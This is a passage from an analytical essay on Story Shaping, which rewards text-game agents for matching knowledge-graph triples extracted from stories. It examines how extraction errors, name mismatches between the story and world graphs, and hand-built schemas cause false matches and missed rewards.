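For KG-A2C, the triple could also come from the game's response, where open information extraction could find it in a sentence like "You drink the coffee". This would work only when the response describes the action in full, and often it doesn't. For example, when KG-A2C takes a jewelled egg in *Zork1*, the game responds only with "Taken."

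Premise 3 depends on which explanation is right, because a command can fail. In the same *Zork1* transcript, the agent types "open nest" and the game replies that the nest is already open. If the program turned every command into a triple, it would record an opening that never happened. An agent trained this way could collect rewards just by typing the right words, if the graph mask allowed them. The program could avoid this by recording only commands that changed something in the game, which Jericho has a tool for detecting. Peng and colleagues don't mention such a check for the world graph.

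Some training runs may also have used no action triples. For the fantasy game, Peng and colleagues had ChatGPT write a story about an adventurer and then list the triples that the story adds. They asked for actions in the form ("I", action, object), but ChatGPT listed only eight objects and their locations, starting with (sword, in, Armory).

An agent can match that triple without touching the sword. When it walks into the armoury, a sword appears in the room's description, so the program adds (sword, in, Armory) to the world graph. The agent is therefore rewarded for visiting the room where the weapons are, even though the story is about arming oneself for a dangerous journey. Not all the agents can have learned this way, because the one trained on the breakfast story usually ate and showered. A reward for entering the kitchen and bathroom would have given it no reason to do either.

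### Language models as graph builders

A language model can build the graph without a fixed list of questions. Before asking about the adventurer, Peng and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a description of the whole fantasy map and asked it to convert the map into triples. ChatGPT correctly placed 28 of the 29 characters and objects named in the description and invented no locations. The exception was a knight on a road, whom ChatGPT recorded as alive but without a location.

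This looks far better than ALBERT's 44%, but the tasks are hardly comparable. The description gave the whole map at once, with every name in quotation marks and next to the right place. An agent in a game discovers the map one room at a time, and its program has to determine at every step which old triples still hold. Q\*BERT had trouble with this in the case of the open window.

Apart from *9:05*, most text games also involve events that matter after they are over, which a graph of the current state does not naturally record. *AriGraph* (2024) combines a knowledge graph with an episodic memory (a memory of past events) for large language model agents. For Story Shaping, a separate record of events would be a more obvious place to store (You, DRINK, coffee) than a graph of rooms and possessions.

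### A true graph of someone else's house

Better extraction would prevent mistakes like the one about the boarded windows, but it can't supply facts that the text hasn't shown. For example, some enemies in *Zork1* move around at random, so a triple that places one in a room may be true when the program adds it and false a few turns later. The agent can't check without going back to the room.

*9:05* is a harder case, because the agent can misunderstand its situation even when every triple is true. Suppose an agent plays Cadre's original game with a perfect extraction program. It wakes up, takes a shower, eats breakfast, picks up the keys and drives to the office. Its world graph gains correct triples such as (You, in, bedroom) and (You, have, keys), but these don't record that the player character is a burglar, or that the house and keys belong to the man he killed.

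The graph has no relation for ownership, so nothing in it is wrong. In Q\*BERT's rules, "have" means the player is carrying something. A man who picks up his own keys and a burglar who picks up his victim's keys therefore produce the same triple. As a result, the agent can match a story about its own morning routine while in someone else's house.

In one of the exemplar stories, the "refined man" leaves "my home" to begin his workday, which might give a triple such as (You, LEAVE, home). To match it, a program would have to add to the graph the false claim that the house in the game is the player's home.

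The agent could find evidence that the home is someone else's, like the body under the bed or the stolen goods visible from outside the car. A perfect program would then add a triple such as (corpse, in, bedroom). But that triple doesn't mean that the player is the murderer or that he has no job to go to. Drawing those conclusions requires combining several clues, and neither graph builder does this.

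The discovery wouldn't change the match reward either, because the agent isn't penalized for a corpse that appears only in the world graph. A player who understands the situation can escape by the freeway, but an agent trained on the breakfast story would still earn its reward for the shower and the Pop-Tart and then go to work.

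## Aligning entities and relations

Premise 4 is that equal triples mean the same thing in both graphs. Story Shaping also needs facts that mean the same thing in the game and the story to have equal triples, or the agent gets no reward for the match. Neither is guaranteed, because one program builds the story graph from a few sentences of prose, while another builds the world graph from room descriptions and lists of possessions.

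Peng and colleagues don't describe a separate step for making the two graphs use the same name for the same entity or relation. When a triple enters the world graph, their program checks whether the story graph contains an identical one, so a single different word prevents a match. The graphs may also differ in capitalization, since their examples name the player "You", while Q\*BERT's printed graphs have "you". The program presumably ignores differences this small, because the agents did learn from the stories, but Peng and colleagues don't describe how.

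The experiments also tested exact matching under fairly favourable conditions, because the storytellers could use the games' own words. Peng and colleagues understood the games when they wrote the stories for their main tests, and they used words from the games such as "coupon", "clothes" and "Pop-Tart". ChatGPT wrote other stories without knowledge of the games, but it received a description of the starting location and could copy words like "bathroom", "wallet" and "keys" from it.

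### Names for people and things

Synonyms are the simplest problem. The word "garments" in a story won't match "clothes" in a game. One of ChatGPT's stories for the shopping game comes close to this. The shopper tries on "the clothing", while the agent in the game types "try clothes".

Spelling can have the same effect. The thug's story contains both "watch maker" and "watchmaker". When ChatGPT listed triples for the thief, it put the small sack of gold in the "Semon hall", though the game has a Sermon hall. An exact check fails because of the missing letter, and this triple was one of only two in the thief's list.

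The stories also refer to the player in different ways. Human storytellers write "I", which the program changes to "You". ChatGPT's first shopping story is about "you", and its story for the bum is partly about "the player". A program that only converts "I" would treat "the player" as a separate person and never reward the agent for doing what "the player" does in the story.

Some names differ because one is more general. The refined man has "breakfast", while the food in *9:05* is a Pop-Tart. Researchers who merge large knowledge graphs call pairing up their contents entity alignment, which *Lambda* (2024) defines as finding equivalent entities, starting from some known pairs. Breakfast and a Pop-Tart aren't equivalent, but eating the Pop-Tart is one way of having breakfast, so a reader would accept it as a match for this story. A storyteller who asks for a Pop-Tart, however, may not accept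 just any breakfast. Places raise the same difficulty. A shopper in one of the mall's stores is still in the mall, but the shopping game treats the mall and the store as two locations.

The opposite problem occurs when two things share a name. In the *Zork1* graphs that Ammanabrolu and colleagues print, "west" is both the shortened name of a place and a direction, so one graph contains the triple (west, in, west). The fantasy game has gold in the dungeon, a small sack of gold in the Sermon Hall, gold bars in a manor, and "gold and shiny things" in a ruined house. In a transcript that Peng and colleagues showed to survey participants, the sack appears as "a gold". If the agent's program also shortened the name, taking the sack would give the same triple as taking the dungeon's gold, the gold in the adventurer's story.

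### Names for relations

The story graph takes most of its relations from VerbAtlas frames, such as DRINK, and uses "in" for places. Q\*BERT's graph has "in", "is", "has", "have" and compass directions. Going by the published rules, the only relation name the two graphs clearly share is "in", so the agent could match the story's places but none of its actions.

Verb triples such as (You, DRINK, coffee) probably come from the agent's commands, and converting a command to a verb frame could introduce errors. A labeller uses the rest of the sentence to decide whether "see" means consulting a doctor or catching sight of one, but the command "see doctor" provides almost no other context.

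The same event can also get different relations in the two graphs, because the story graph records the action and the agent's graph records its result. When a storyteller writes that someone gets a sword, the story graph contains a verb triple. When the agent picks up a sword, Q\*BERT's rules add (you, have, sword).

If a program treated getting and having as the same relation, it would sometimes reward the agent for things it hadn't done. In the game about seeing a doctor, for example, the player starts with money. If the story had someone withdraw cash first, the agent would match that part without taking any action.

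The order of the entities in a triple also affects matching. Passive sentences in the exemplar story should cause little trouble, because semantic role labelling identifies who acts wherever the name appears in the sentence. KG-A2C's graph builder doesn't do this, because it uses open information extraction, which stays close to the original wording. "The sword is held by the knight" might become (sword, is held by, knight), which doesn't match (knight, holds, sword). Q\*BERT's two ways of recording a lamp in the kitchen, (kitchen, has, lamp) and (lamp, in, kitchen), wouldn't match each other either.

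### Two kinds of error

The table below compares exact matching with a human reader's judgement. The triples are illustrations based on the stories, games and rules, not software output. TRY and TAKE may not be the actual frame names.

| Story graph | World graph | Exact matching | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (You, EAT, Pop-Tart) | (You, EAT, Pop-Tart) | Match | Same act |
| (You, TRY, clothing) | (You, TRY, clothes) | No match | Same act |
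| (You, EAT, breakfast) | (You, EAT, Pop-Tart) | No match | This is breakfast |
| (You, TAKE, sword) | (You, have, sword) | No match | Same result, unless the agent started with the sword |
| (lamp, in, kitchen) | (kitchen, has, lamp) | No match | Same fact |
| (You, TAKE, gold), about the gold in the dungeon | (You, TAKE, gold), after taking the sack in the Sermon Hall | Match | Different gold |
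| (You, have, keys), about the narrator's own keys | (You, have, keys), after the burglar takes the dead man's keys | Match | Different situation |
| (You, DRINK, coffee) | Nothing, because *9:05* has no coffee | No match | Nothing to match |

The clothing, breakfast, sword and lamp are false misses, because the agent did what the story describes but gets no match reward. The gold and the keys are false matches, because the agent gets the reward for something the story doesn't describe.

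A false miss is harmless if the agent has to do the act anyway to reach another reward. If (You, in, kitchen) fails to match, for example, the agent still has to enter the kitchen to get the reward for the Pop-Tart. But showering doesn't lead to anything else in *9:05*, so if the shower triple fails to match, the agent has no reason to shower. False misses are therefore most likely to remove optional acts like this, which are the main reason for giving the agent a story.

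A false match can do more damage, because training steers the agent towards whatever earns reward soonest. Suppose the sack and the dungeon's gold produce the same triple. From the start of the fantasy game, the agent needs two steps to take the sack and five to take the gold. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth 81% of its full value for the sack and 59% for the gold.

Once the agent has the sack, the triple is already in its world graph, so taking the dungeon's gold earns no match reward. The false match therefore rewards an unwanted act and removes the reward for the right one. In the adventurer's story, the agent would still have a reason to go to the dungeon, because it could earn match rewards for the jewelry, gold cups and goblet. If the story mentioned only the gold, the match reward would give the agent no reason to go there.

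### Verb classes and alias lists

Story Shaping aligns some relations. VerbAtlas gives verbs with similar meanings the same name in the story's graph, and the game's action templates group interchangeable verbs for the agent. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht give "carry/hold/take" and "drop/throw/discard/put" as examples of these groups.

These alias lists come from the games, so they are reliable about what a command does but less so about what a verb means. One of the templates that Peng and colleagues print lists "drink" and "eat" as aliases, but VerbAtlas separates them. If a program named each action after the first verb in its template, eating a Pop-Tart would enter the world graph as (You, DRINK, Pop-Tart), which would not match the story's EAT triple. Peng and colleagues don't describe how they choose the verb, and no one has published a measurement of how often the templates and VerbAtlas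 agree.

Neither resource groups objects. A synonym dictionary could link "garments" to "clothes", but it wouldn't show that the Pop-Tart is the only breakfast in the house.

### Comparing words as numbers

Quixote, the older bank-robbery system, matched story events to actions using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. Harrison and Riedl added up the word vectors in each story sentence and in each action label, then compared the two sums using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

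A plot event was a cluster of sentences that described the same thing. The similarity between an event E and an action A was the average over the event's sentences:

sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A)

Here n is the number of sentences in the event, and e is the vector of each sentence in turn. If the result was above a threshold, the action counted as performing the event. Quixote deleted events that had no matching action. Before this step there were about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only slightly in the order of events. The table shows the results for the three thresholds that Harrison and Riedl tried.

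| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the plot tree | The robbery the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | The police never appear |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Similar to the result with hand-made matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Showing the gun earns reward for many different events |

With a matching threshold of 0.8, the program missed correct matches and dropped the police from the story. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 produced false matches, which rewarded the agent for the wrong actions. For example, no action in the game corresponds to John, the robber, seeing Sally, the teller, but the program had to accept any action that scored above the threshold.

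The middle setting still missed some correct matches. It found no match for the police arriving or for Sally taking the money from the cash register, but the agent learned both because later events depended on them. Harrison and Riedl could only judge whether 0.7 was the right threshold by training the agent and looking at what it did, and another game or set of stories might need a different value. They also didn't report what share of the matches was correct.

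Adding up word vectors loses the order of the words. "John shoots Sally" and "Sally shoots John" have the same sum, so this method can't detect when the subject and object are swapped. Triples keep the subject and object apart, so a program that compared each position separately would avoid the problem.

Quixote also gave smaller rewards for doubtful matches. It multiplied a base reward of 2 by the similarity, so a match with similarity 0.6 received 1.2 and one with 0.8 received 1.6. Every other action lost the agent 1 point, so even a weak false match left it much better off than no match.

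The crowd workers who wrote the stories had to call the characters John and Sally, write one verb per sentence and avoid pronouns. These instructions had already removed many of the naming problems, so ordinary stories would have been a harder test.

### Asking a language model to choose

A language model can compare what two names mean in context. Zhang and Soh (2024), in *Extract, Define, Canonicalize*, did this for relations. Canonicalization means replacing different names for the same thing with one standard name. Their method has three steps:

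1. A language model extracts triples from a text, using any relation names it likes.
2. A language model writes a definition of each relation.
3. A program turns the definitions into vectors and finds the closest relations in a standard list. A language model then picks one of them or answers "none of the above".

For a sentence about the astronaut Alan Shepard, the model first extracted (Alan Shepard, participatedIn, Apollo 14). It defined "participatedIn" as taking part in an event or mission. The candidates from the list included "mission" and "season", and the model chose "mission". If it had chosen none, the program would have dropped the triple.

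When there is no standard list of relations, the program builds one as it goes, adding each relation that doesn't fit an existing name. Zhang and Soh tested this version on three collections of factual text. Two people who didn't know how the system worked judged whether the resulting triples were correct and meaningful.

| Collection | Correct before merging names | After merging by language model | After merging by CESI | Relation names before and after merging by language model |
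|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 98.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 529 → 200 |
| REBEL | 90.3% | 86.7% | 50.4% | 667 → 225 |
| Wiki-NRE | 90.9% | 89.8% | 75.3% | 204 → 106 |

CESI, an older method that groups relations by the similarity of their vectors, put "place of birth", "cause of death" and three other relations into one group called "date of death". The language model removed more than half of the names in two collections and nearly half in the third, while making only 1% to 4% of triples wrong. This is good evidence that asking a model to check each proposed merger prevents many false matches. The figures don't measure false misses, because they don't count the duplicate names that remain.

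Scores were lower when the program had to reproduce reference triples using a fixed list of relations, a task closer to what Story Shaping needs. With GPT-3.5-turbo extracting the triples and a second round of refinement, they ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 out of 1, even with credit for partial matches. Extraction errors lowered these scores, but some triples counted as errors were correct. For a sentence naming three actors in the film *Romany Love*, the program extracted all three, but the reference contained only one. Newer models would probably do better.

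In Story Shaping, the standard list could consist of the game's relations and the verbs in its templates. Alignment would be cheap, since Zhang and Soh paid about $0.009 per example and a program could align a story once, before training. However, their main method standardizes only relations, so it could map "get" to "take" but would leave "clothing" and "clothes" separate.

*Wikontic* (2025) also merges duplicate entities. It checks triples against the types and rules in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base that volunteers maintain. These checks should help with ordinary objects, but less with fictional ones like the fantasy game's "granite kingdom seal".

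*AutoOntic* (2026) groups relation names by vector similarity, then asks a language model whether to merge or split each group, and repeats this until the list of names stops shrinking. It also allows triples to have qualifiers for time, place or condition. These could preserve details such as drinking the coffee in the kitchen, but the match reward would then need a rule for triples that differ only in a qualifier.

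No published system that trains agents from stories appears to use these canonicalization methods. Peng and colleagues came closest by giving ChatGPT the fantasy game's map before asking it for story triples, so that it could use the map's names. Of the eleven triples it listed for the adventurer, the thief and the bum, all but the one with the "Semon hall" are identical to triples in the map graph it had made earlier. That is a good result, but both sets of triples came from ChatGPT, whereas the agent's world graph came from KG-A2C and could use different names.

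The group's next paper avoided the alignment problem because it used no story graph. Cui and colleagues trained agents to play a thief and an adventurer with a reward scheme that they call equivalent to Story Shaping, except that they wrote the rewards by hand to make the experiments more controlled.

### Using the neighbouring facts

Another way to match entities is to compare the facts around them. If the story has a "blade" in the armoury and the game has a "sword" there, their shared location is evidence that they are the same object. Entity alignment methods usually start with some known pairs, called seeds. They turn each entity and its neighbours into a vector, then match entities whose vectors are close. In Story Shaping, entities with the same name in both graphs, such as "kitchen", could be the seeds.

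The usual measure of accuracy is Hits@k. *Towards Effective and Efficient Graph Alignment without Supervision* (2026), which uses no seeds, defines it as the share of entities whose true partner is among the k most likely candidates. Hits@1 therefore measures how often the most likely candidate is the true partner.

The number of seeds makes a large difference. *Knowing When to Trust Images* (2026) describes a method that also uses pictures of the entities, and tests it with 50% and 80% of the known pairs as seeds. It led the next-best method in Hits@1 by 9.2–20.0% with 50% and by 6.0–13.6% with 80%. The lead shrank because most methods improve with more seeds. For a story with eight entities, 50% would mean matching four in advance, and it might be simpler for a person to match all eight.

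Story graphs also contain very little structure. In ChatGPT's triples for the adventurer, the only fact about the sword, shield, armour and bow is that each is in the armoury, so swapping the sword and the bow would leave the shape of the graph unchanged. Comparing neighbouring facts could narrow "blade" down to those four objects, but identifying it as the sword would require knowing what the word means.

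A language model can use names and neighbours together to align entities. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model each entity's name, type, properties and relationships up to two links away, and asks how likely the entities are to be the same. The prompt forbids outside knowledge. Story Shaping would need to drop that rule, because neither graph contains the idea that a Pop-Tart can be breakfast.

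*Predicate Importance Estimation and Decoupled Rationale-Score Distillation for Entity Alignment* (2026) notes that such models can be unreliable on specialized relations and can take a lot of compute to run on every pair. The compute would matter little here because the game vocabulary for *9:05* has 296 words, so a story with ten entities would need at most 2,960 comparisons. The shortage of facts weakens neighbour-based methods but makes it practical to check every pair. No one appears to have published a trial of neighbour-based alignment with stories and agents, and the same is true of canonicalization.

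### Things the game doesn't contain

Some entities, which researchers call dangling entities, have no partner in the other graph. For example, *9:05* has no coffee, and the shopping game lacks the directory that ChatGPT's shopper uses to find a store. According to *Investigating Graph Structure Information for Entity Alignment with Dangling Cases* (2023), nearly all earlier work assumed that every entity had exactly one partner.

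Peng and colleagues treat dangling entities as harmless because a triple that never matches adds no reward. The agent trained on the story with the directory still bought its clothes, and agents trained on ChatGPT's stories finished every test game. Human raters mostly preferred these agents to ones trained without a story.

Forcing a match would often be worse, as it was for Quixote at its loosest threshold. *Dangling-Aware Entity Alignment with Mixed High-Order Proximities* (2022) describes a similar problem, hubness, in which a few entities are the closest match for many others. Its method first identifies entities that have no counterpart, then aligns the rest.

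However, an essential part of the story can disappear in the same way as the coffee. In the exemplar story for the doctor game, the narrator sees a doctor and gets a prescription before buying medicine. The game also lets the player get the medicine from a drug store without seeing a doctor. If the story used "physician" where the game used "doctor", and the prescription also failed to match, an agent could earn its rewards for the hot water and the shower, buy the medicine and win. Finishing the game is therefore no evidence that the important parts of the story matched.

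Quixote shows how this can go unnoticed. Harrison and Riedl counted the agent's robbery as consistent if it followed one of the plots used for training. At the strictest threshold, the program had already deleted the police from those plots, so a robbery without police passed the test.

Peng and colleagues are right that the agent should ignore coffee it can't find, but the program could still report the unmatched triple to the storyteller. It would first have to work out whether the object is absent from the game, has another name, or hasn't been found yet. *An Accurate Unsupervised Method for Joint Entity Alignment and Dangling Entity Detection* (2022) points out that proving an entity has no match means checking it against everything in the other graph, which is almost impossible by hand when the graph is large.

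In a text game, that check is feasible if the program uses the game's full vocabulary rather than the agent's own graph, which contains only what the agent has discovered so far. A storyteller who saw "coffee" and "physician" on a short list of unmatched words could ignore "coffee" and change "physician" to "doctor" before training began.

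## Where hand-built schemas enter

When a storyteller changes "physician" to "doctor" so that the program can find a match, they are designing a reward, though with far less effort than a programmer who codes one. Story Shaping is attractive because a story seems to replace that code, but how much it replaces depends on what people had decided before anyone wrote the story.

Much of that is in schemas, which are fixed lists of permitted entity types, relations or extraction rules that people write in advance. The table shows the schemas in Story Shaping, along with the game map and the story.

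| Decision | Written for | What it fixes | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb inventory | English in general | Which actions count as the same | Different acts earn the same reward, or the same act earns none |
| Question list | Text games in general | Which facts the agent can record about its surroundings | Other facts never enter the world graph |
| Extraction rules | All stories or all games | Which parts of a text become triples | Words such as "not" disappear |
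| Action templates and verb aliases | One game | Which commands the agent can compose | The agent can't do what the story describes, or the act gets the wrong name |
| Game map | One game | Which places, things and people exist, and how far apart they are | The story has nothing to match, or a rewarded act is too far away to be worth the trip |
| Wording of the story | One task | Which triples can earn the match reward | The agent finishes the task without the intended acts |

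The verb inventory and the question list existed before Story Shaping, and Peng and colleagues could reuse them for every task, but nobody designed them for these stories. VerbAtlas, for example, turns "Jenny lived in Georgia" into a triple with the relation EXIST_LIVE. Judging by its name, this frame doesn't distinguish living somewhere from existing there.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced the questions to replace an older agent's extraction rules. A language model now finds the answers, but people still choose what to ask. No question covers what other characters have, so when the player in the shopping game gives money to the staff, the answers can show that the player no longer has it, but not that the staff do.

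The action templates make learning far more practical. In *Zork1*, they reduce the number of possible commands from about 1.64 × 10¹⁴ five-word commands to about 1.15 × 10⁸. But they also limit which parts of a story the agent can act out.

The aliases can also group acts that a storyteller would keep apart, such as "drink" and "eat". Another template in Peng and colleagues' paper treats "apply", "ask" and "put" as interchangeable, so asking a doctor about a prescription could enter the graph as applying something.

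Peng and colleagues also removed conversation from the fantasy game. The LIGHT platform lets characters talk to each other, but the researchers restricted the agent to physical actions because dialogue would add complexity that their experiments didn't need. This restriction is reasonable for a story about stealing gold, but it would rule out a story whose hero apologises or asks before taking something, and good manners often consist of such acts.

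### The map as part of the lesson

For the fantasy game, Peng and colleagues built a large map with something for each of their four characters, such as weapons for the adventurer and gold bars for the thief. The placement is more deliberate in the later papers. In *Thespian*, Cui and colleagues put dragons on the map for an adventurer to kill and a donations box in a sanctuary for a thief to rob. Beyond the starting area, the path splits into one branch with rewards only for the thief and another with rewards only for the adventurer.

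A map like this can steer an agent by itself. *Thespian* describes an agent that learns several characters and switches between them using a learned code for each. When Cui and colleagues replaced the code with random numbers, the agent still collected an average of 72.7% of the adventurer's rewards, compared with 10.7% of the thief's. They suggest that the environment may favour the adventurer's branch. The map is only part of the explanation, because the adventurer's score varied widely between games and the agent had already trained on both characters.

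The map can also make up for something missing from the triples. In the stories in the 2024 paper by Cui and colleagues, the thief and the hunter avoid the dungeon and cross a swamp instead. Their lists of rewarded behaviours don't include a route, but the thief's story places a graveyard with valuable heirlooms in the swamp, and the hunter shoots a frog there. An agent has to go through the swamp to earn those rewards, so it appears to have learned the storyteller's preference for that route. This apparent preference would disappear if someone moved the graveyard next to the dungeon.

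### Stories that use the game's own names

The human-written stories for the fantasy game closely follow its map. The adventurer gets a sword, a shield, armour and a bow from the armoury, and then gold, jewelry, gold cups and a golden goblet from the dungeon. Peng and colleagues gave ChatGPT a map description that lists the same eight objects in the same order within each room.

The thief's story works the same way. He enters the Hillside Manor for the gold bars and the Sermon Hall for the small sack of gold. The bum leaves Simple Town and stops at the Town Square for the donations, while the thug looks for the watchmaker in the Sermon Hall. All four characters leave through the Meadow, where the game ends. The stories contain a few general words for what the characters want, such as "treasure", "valuables" and "coins", but each object or person that matters to the plot keeps its name from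 the game.

So the author had already aligned the story with the game. Someone who hadn't seen the map might have written that the thief robs a mansion and then a church. A reader would understand this, but exact matching would not connect those words to the Hillside Manor or the Sermon Hall. The author also had to know that the game contains several kinds of gold and what each is called.

The experiment can still test whether match rewards change an agent's behaviour, and for that purpose it makes sense to avoid failures caused by a wrong name. But these stories provide little evidence that a person who doesn't know the game could train the agent by telling it a story, which is the use that would save the most work.

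### Dictating the triples to ChatGPT

In January 2023, Peng and colleagues had ChatGPT write the stories for the fantasy game and turn them into triples. In the main text, they describe ChatGPT as unfamiliar with the game worlds, but for this more complex game they first gave it the whole map.

The prompt put the names of objects and characters in quotation marks and ended with a statement that these were the relevant ones, so people had chosen the entities before ChatGPT wrote anything. They also chose the goal by asking how to get gold. Then they introduced each character, asked which method would suit him, and told ChatGPT to name the items he would use and the place where he would finish.

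The results read more like advice than stories. ChatGPT suggests that the adventurer visit the armoury for equipment, search the dungeon for treasure and finish at the Meadow.

Peng and colleagues next specified the form of the triples and asked which ones the story would add to the graph. The table compares their instructions with the output for the adventurer. The middle column is an inference about what they wanted.

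| Instruction | Expected triples | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Write actions as ("I", action, object), with "get" instead of "grab" | ("I", "get", "sword") and seven others | None |
| Add the effect of each action, using "you" for states | ("you", "has", "sword") and seven others | None |
| Give the player's final location | ("you", "in", "Meadow") | None |
| Change a triple only if something moves to another state | No starting positions | Eight starting positions, including ("sword", "in", "Armory") |
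| Leave out "go" | No triples for travel | None |
| Leave out potential actions | Unclear, because the story is advice | No actions at all |

On this reading, the right answer has seventeen triples, and ChatGPT gave none of them. Its eight triples place the sword and the other objects where they were before the story began, and none records that the player gets or has anything. The map graph already contained all eight, so adding them would change nothing. The lists for the thief and the bum have the same fault.

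The prompt may have caused part of the problem. ChatGPT had written that it "might be best" to visit the armoury and that the player "can" then visit the dungeon. Read literally, these are potential actions, which the instructions excluded, so a model that followed them perfectly might have returned an empty list. Newer models would probably work out what the researchers meant, but someone would still have to notice that a rule against potential actions doesn't suit a story written as advice.

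Even the expected triples would have needed further work, because the prompt calls the player "I" in actions and "you" in states, while exact matching requires a single name.

The rule excluding "go" was useful, though. In the bum's story, ChatGPT gives wrong directions to the Ruined House, telling the player to turn west at the road, which leads to the dungeon according to the map. Because of the rule, the wrong turn never enters the graph, and the one triple for the bum gives the right location for the gold.

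### What the agent would learn from them

Peng and colleagues present these triples as a demonstration and don't state whether they trained an agent on them, so what follows is an inference about what would happen if they did. It assumes that the agent's world graph uses the same names and that the program adds an object's location when the agent first sees the object.

The agent starts in Simple Town. Three moves take it to the armoury, where it sees the sword, shield, armour and bow, so four triples match at once. Another three take it to the dungeon, where it sees the gold, jewelry, cups and goblet, and the other four triples match. Three more take it to the Meadow. In nine moves, it has collected every match reward and won the game without picking up anything.

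Picking up all eight objects would earn no further match reward and would delay the win by eight commands. With the discount factor of 0.9, the 5-point win is worth 5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 1.94 at the start if the agent only looks, and 5 × 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.83 if it also takes everything. The exploration reward might encourage the agent to pick up objects early in training, when facts such as (you, have, sword) are new. After that, the agent does better by leaving the objects where they are.

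The thief's list has only two triples, and the one with the misspelt "Semon hall" can't match. An agent trained on this list would go to the Hillside Manor, look at the gold bars and leave. The bum's only triple places "gold and shiny things" in the Ruined House. On the map that ChatGPT received, the only way to the Meadow is through that house, so every agent that wins the game earns this reward, and the bum's story wouldn't change where the agent goes.

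All of these triples are true, and most use the game's exact names, but they record the wrong type of fact. A matching program can't detect that the storyteller cared about having the sword rather than seeing it, so a person has to build that distinction into the schema.

### Keeping only the triples about "you"

A later paper from the group contains a rule that would catch this mistake. Zhou, Peng and Riedl (2023), in *Dialogue Shaping*, built three games on the LIGHT platform, including one in which the player has to kill a dragon. They had one ChatGPT session play a character who knows the game and another ask it questions. The second session then turned the answers into a graph, using a format the researchers specified with examples such as (you, have, rugs).

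Before training, Zhou and colleagues deleted every triple whose subject wasn't "you", because they cared only about what the agent had to do. This filter would keep (you, have, sword) but delete (sword, in, Armory). It would also delete all eleven of ChatGPT's triples for the adventurer, thief and bum. That would be a better failure than rewarding an agent for looking at swords, because an empty graph is easy to notice before training.

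The filter works for the dragon because the player only needs to have the sword. It would be too strict for a story in which the important change happens to something else. If the thug's story produced (watchmaker, is, dead), the filter would remove it but keep a triple for the thug hitting him.

People supplied the information in the dialogue, so it saves less human work than it appears to. Zhou and colleagues told the first session how the game was laid out, where the objects were, and that only a sword can kill the dragon. They also had to tell the second session, which asked the questions, to follow up on "yes" answers and drop a line of questioning after a "no". Without these instructions, it kept asking whether someone could trap the dragon or reason with it.

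The agent with the resulting graph learned the best way to play the dragon game in about 10,000 training steps, while an agent without it needed about 90,000. This is strong evidence that a few good triples can help an agent, but a person who already knew about the sword could have written (you, have, sword) directly.

### Rewards written by hand

In *Thespian*, Cui and colleagues wrote the rewards directly "to make more controlled experiments". They rewarded the thief for acts such as getting a hidden dagger, and the adventurer for acts such as getting armour and killing monsters, in any order.

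Building the schemas by hand makes sense because the goal was to find out whether a single agent could learn several characters. If the rewards had been extracted from stories and the agent had played the thief badly, it might have been unclear whether the fault lay with the agent or a missing triple. That also shows how much uncertainty the extraction adds.

In their experiments, a standard KG-A2C agent trained only on the thief's rewards collected 93.2% of them, and one trained only on the adventurer's rewards collected 99.3%. So the agents learn well from rewards for a set of separate acts when a person picks the acts. The results don't show whether software can pick the acts from a story, which is the other half of the method.

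It is harder to tell where the rewards in the 2024 paper came from. When discussing earlier work, Cui and colleagues say their rewards are manually crafted instead of inferred from stories. But in the background section they say they follow Story Shaping and convert stories into knowledge graphs, and in the appendix they present the rewarded behaviours as the result of triples from the stories.

The first statement may be a leftover, because the same sentence appears word for word in *Thespian*. But the lists of behaviours also suggest that people helped write them. Of the 23 behaviours, 14 use the verb "get" and nine use "hit", whereas characters in the stories purchase, steal, grab and find things, and slay, stab and shoot their victims. VerbAtlas seems unlikely to put purchasing and stealing in the same frame.

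The lists also leave out acts that a program should have found easily. The hoarder gets a drink from the tavern, and the hunter collects the wolf and the snake after killing them, but none of these acts is rewarded. Most likely, though this is an inference, someone wrote the stories and then chose or edited the rewards to fit the game's commands and objects. If so, both statements are partly true, because the stories provided the ideas for the rewards and people decided which ones counted.

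### Does the story remove the design work or move it?

The best argument for Story Shaping is that it saves effort over many tasks. Linguists needed a lot of time to build VerbAtlas, but they only had to do it once. Each new task then takes a few sentences of story instead of new reward code. People who can't program can also write a story, and Harrison and Riedl gave this as the purpose of Quixote, their earlier system.

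Story Shaping saves little work in the published experiments. Peng and colleagues wrote seven stories for their main tests and also coded the acts that mattered in each story to score the agents afterwards. They coded only twenty acts in total, eight of them in the adventurer's story, and could have used that code as the training reward. The method would save more work with hundreds of stories, provided the storytellers didn't have to study each game's vocabulary first.

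The main argument against the method is that a schema limits what any story can convey. Better writing can fix a wrong name, but it can't add a kind of fact that the schema leaves out. A programmer can make the thief lose points for going near the priest, reward the adventurer for entering the dungeon only if he is already armed, or make coffee worth less than breakfast. A storyteller can describe all three preferences in plain English, but Story Shaping has no triple for avoiding the priest, doesn't record whether the adventurer was armed before he entered, and can't mark the coffee as optional.

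Reusing a schema also means reusing its mistakes. A programmer's slip affects one task, but a bad alias can affect every story told about a game. Likewise, one correction to the alias list improves every later story. A schema is therefore worth building if someone checks it, but Peng and colleagues report no check of the triples that theirs produced.

In the fantasy game, the storyteller seems to have avoided writing reward code but still had to decide which acts to reward. The thief's story mainly requires getting the gold bars and the small sack of gold, and a programmer's reward would list the same two acts under the same names. The stories that ChatGPT wrote for *9:05* and the shopping game are better evidence for the method, because ChatGPT chose the acts itself after seeing only the starting point.

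A direct test would train one agent on the graph the software extracts from a story and another on a graph a careful reader writes from the same story, then compare the two agents. Harrison and Riedl did something similar with Quixote, using matches made by hand as the upper limit for the automatic ones. Peng and colleagues compare their agents only with agents that have no story or a different one, so their results don't show how much of each story the schema lost.

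## Measuring how far two graphs resemble each other

Even if a careful reader wrote the story graph, a program would still need a rule for measuring how closely the agent's world resembles it. Premise 5 depends on that rule because it equates raising the overlap between the graphs with acting as the storyteller intended. Peng and colleagues describe the reward in their abstract in terms of the "similarity" between the two graphs, but their program only counts, at each step, the triples that have just entered the world graph and also appear in the story graph.

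### The match count and coverage

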